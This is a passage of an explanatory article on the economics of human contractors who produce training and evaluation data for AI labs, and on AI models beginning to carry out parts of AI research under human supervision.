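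Mercor could have grown by taking business from its rivals, but at least one smaller company, Micro1, has also grown quickly. Its gross annual revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia. A stronger objection is that some of these companies' revenue comes from evaluations, which measure what a model can do and may never be used to train it.

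Foody also told Fast Company that AI laboratories want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply. Contractors' experiences don't fit that claim very well. A communications expert who worked for another, unnamed broker told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that the number of people on her project tripled. Other people took new tasks within seconds, and her billed time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Both accounts may be true if specialists such as cardiologists are scarce but there are more writers than the work requires.

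Other evidence suggests that each kind of work is temporary. A speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said the model learned from her corrections so quickly that she was needed less within weeks. According to Al Bayan, projects in a field tend to shrink once the model has learned the skill. Longreads concludes that people take years to develop expertise and will eventually run out of skills to sell.

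But a cancelled project isn't always a sign of this. Katya, a former journalist whose story opens the Verge investigation, lost her first Mercor project within days of starting, without being told why. The client might have changed its plans or run out of budget. A team of 30 at the Russian company Yandex also lost a two-year project without explanation.

Changes in the tasks are more informative. A task that was hard enough to sell a year ago may now be worthless. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge, writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

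The two readings are compatible. Developers can stop paying for one skill after another and still spend more each year, as long as their models always lack another skill. Whether that continues depends on how much is left to teach. Foody points out that the United States has more than 800 occupations, and that each includes work nobody has tested models on. He adds that every company has its own systems, policies and standards, which no model has learned in advance. The need to teach this second kind of knowledge should last longer, because policies change. But a model with access to a company's files could learn much of it without a contractor. Foody expects that in ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents, though he runs a company that would profit from this.

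Mercor's financial forecasts imply that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. They currently receive about two thirds, which leaves a gross margin of about a third. The company expects that margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors remain its main direct cost, their share would fall to roughly 44% by 2030. Their total pay could still rise if revenue grows enough.

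Suppliers have several ways to get more data out of each hour of human work. Micro1 sells automatically generated data, such as video descriptions, and can sell the same data to several clients, at gross margins of 80% to 90%. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications where AI agents can practise. People have to build these practice environments, but they don't have to grade each attempt. Some researchers think the environments could replace human feedback for some tasks.

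### Who does the research?

Developers also pay their own staff to decide what to train, design the experiments and interpret the results. Models have begun to take over some of this work as well.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and they may have overestimated it, as DeepSeek's model overrated its own proofs.

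OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says "people still set our research priorities." Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

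Anthropic estimated how much of its own research Claude leads, while OpenAI judged whether its own system could do a certain kind of task. Because these are different measures, the 26% doesn't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI.

Neither measure covers training data. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research and still order rubrics from doctors, and people could still choose every experiment at a company that had stopped buying rubrics.
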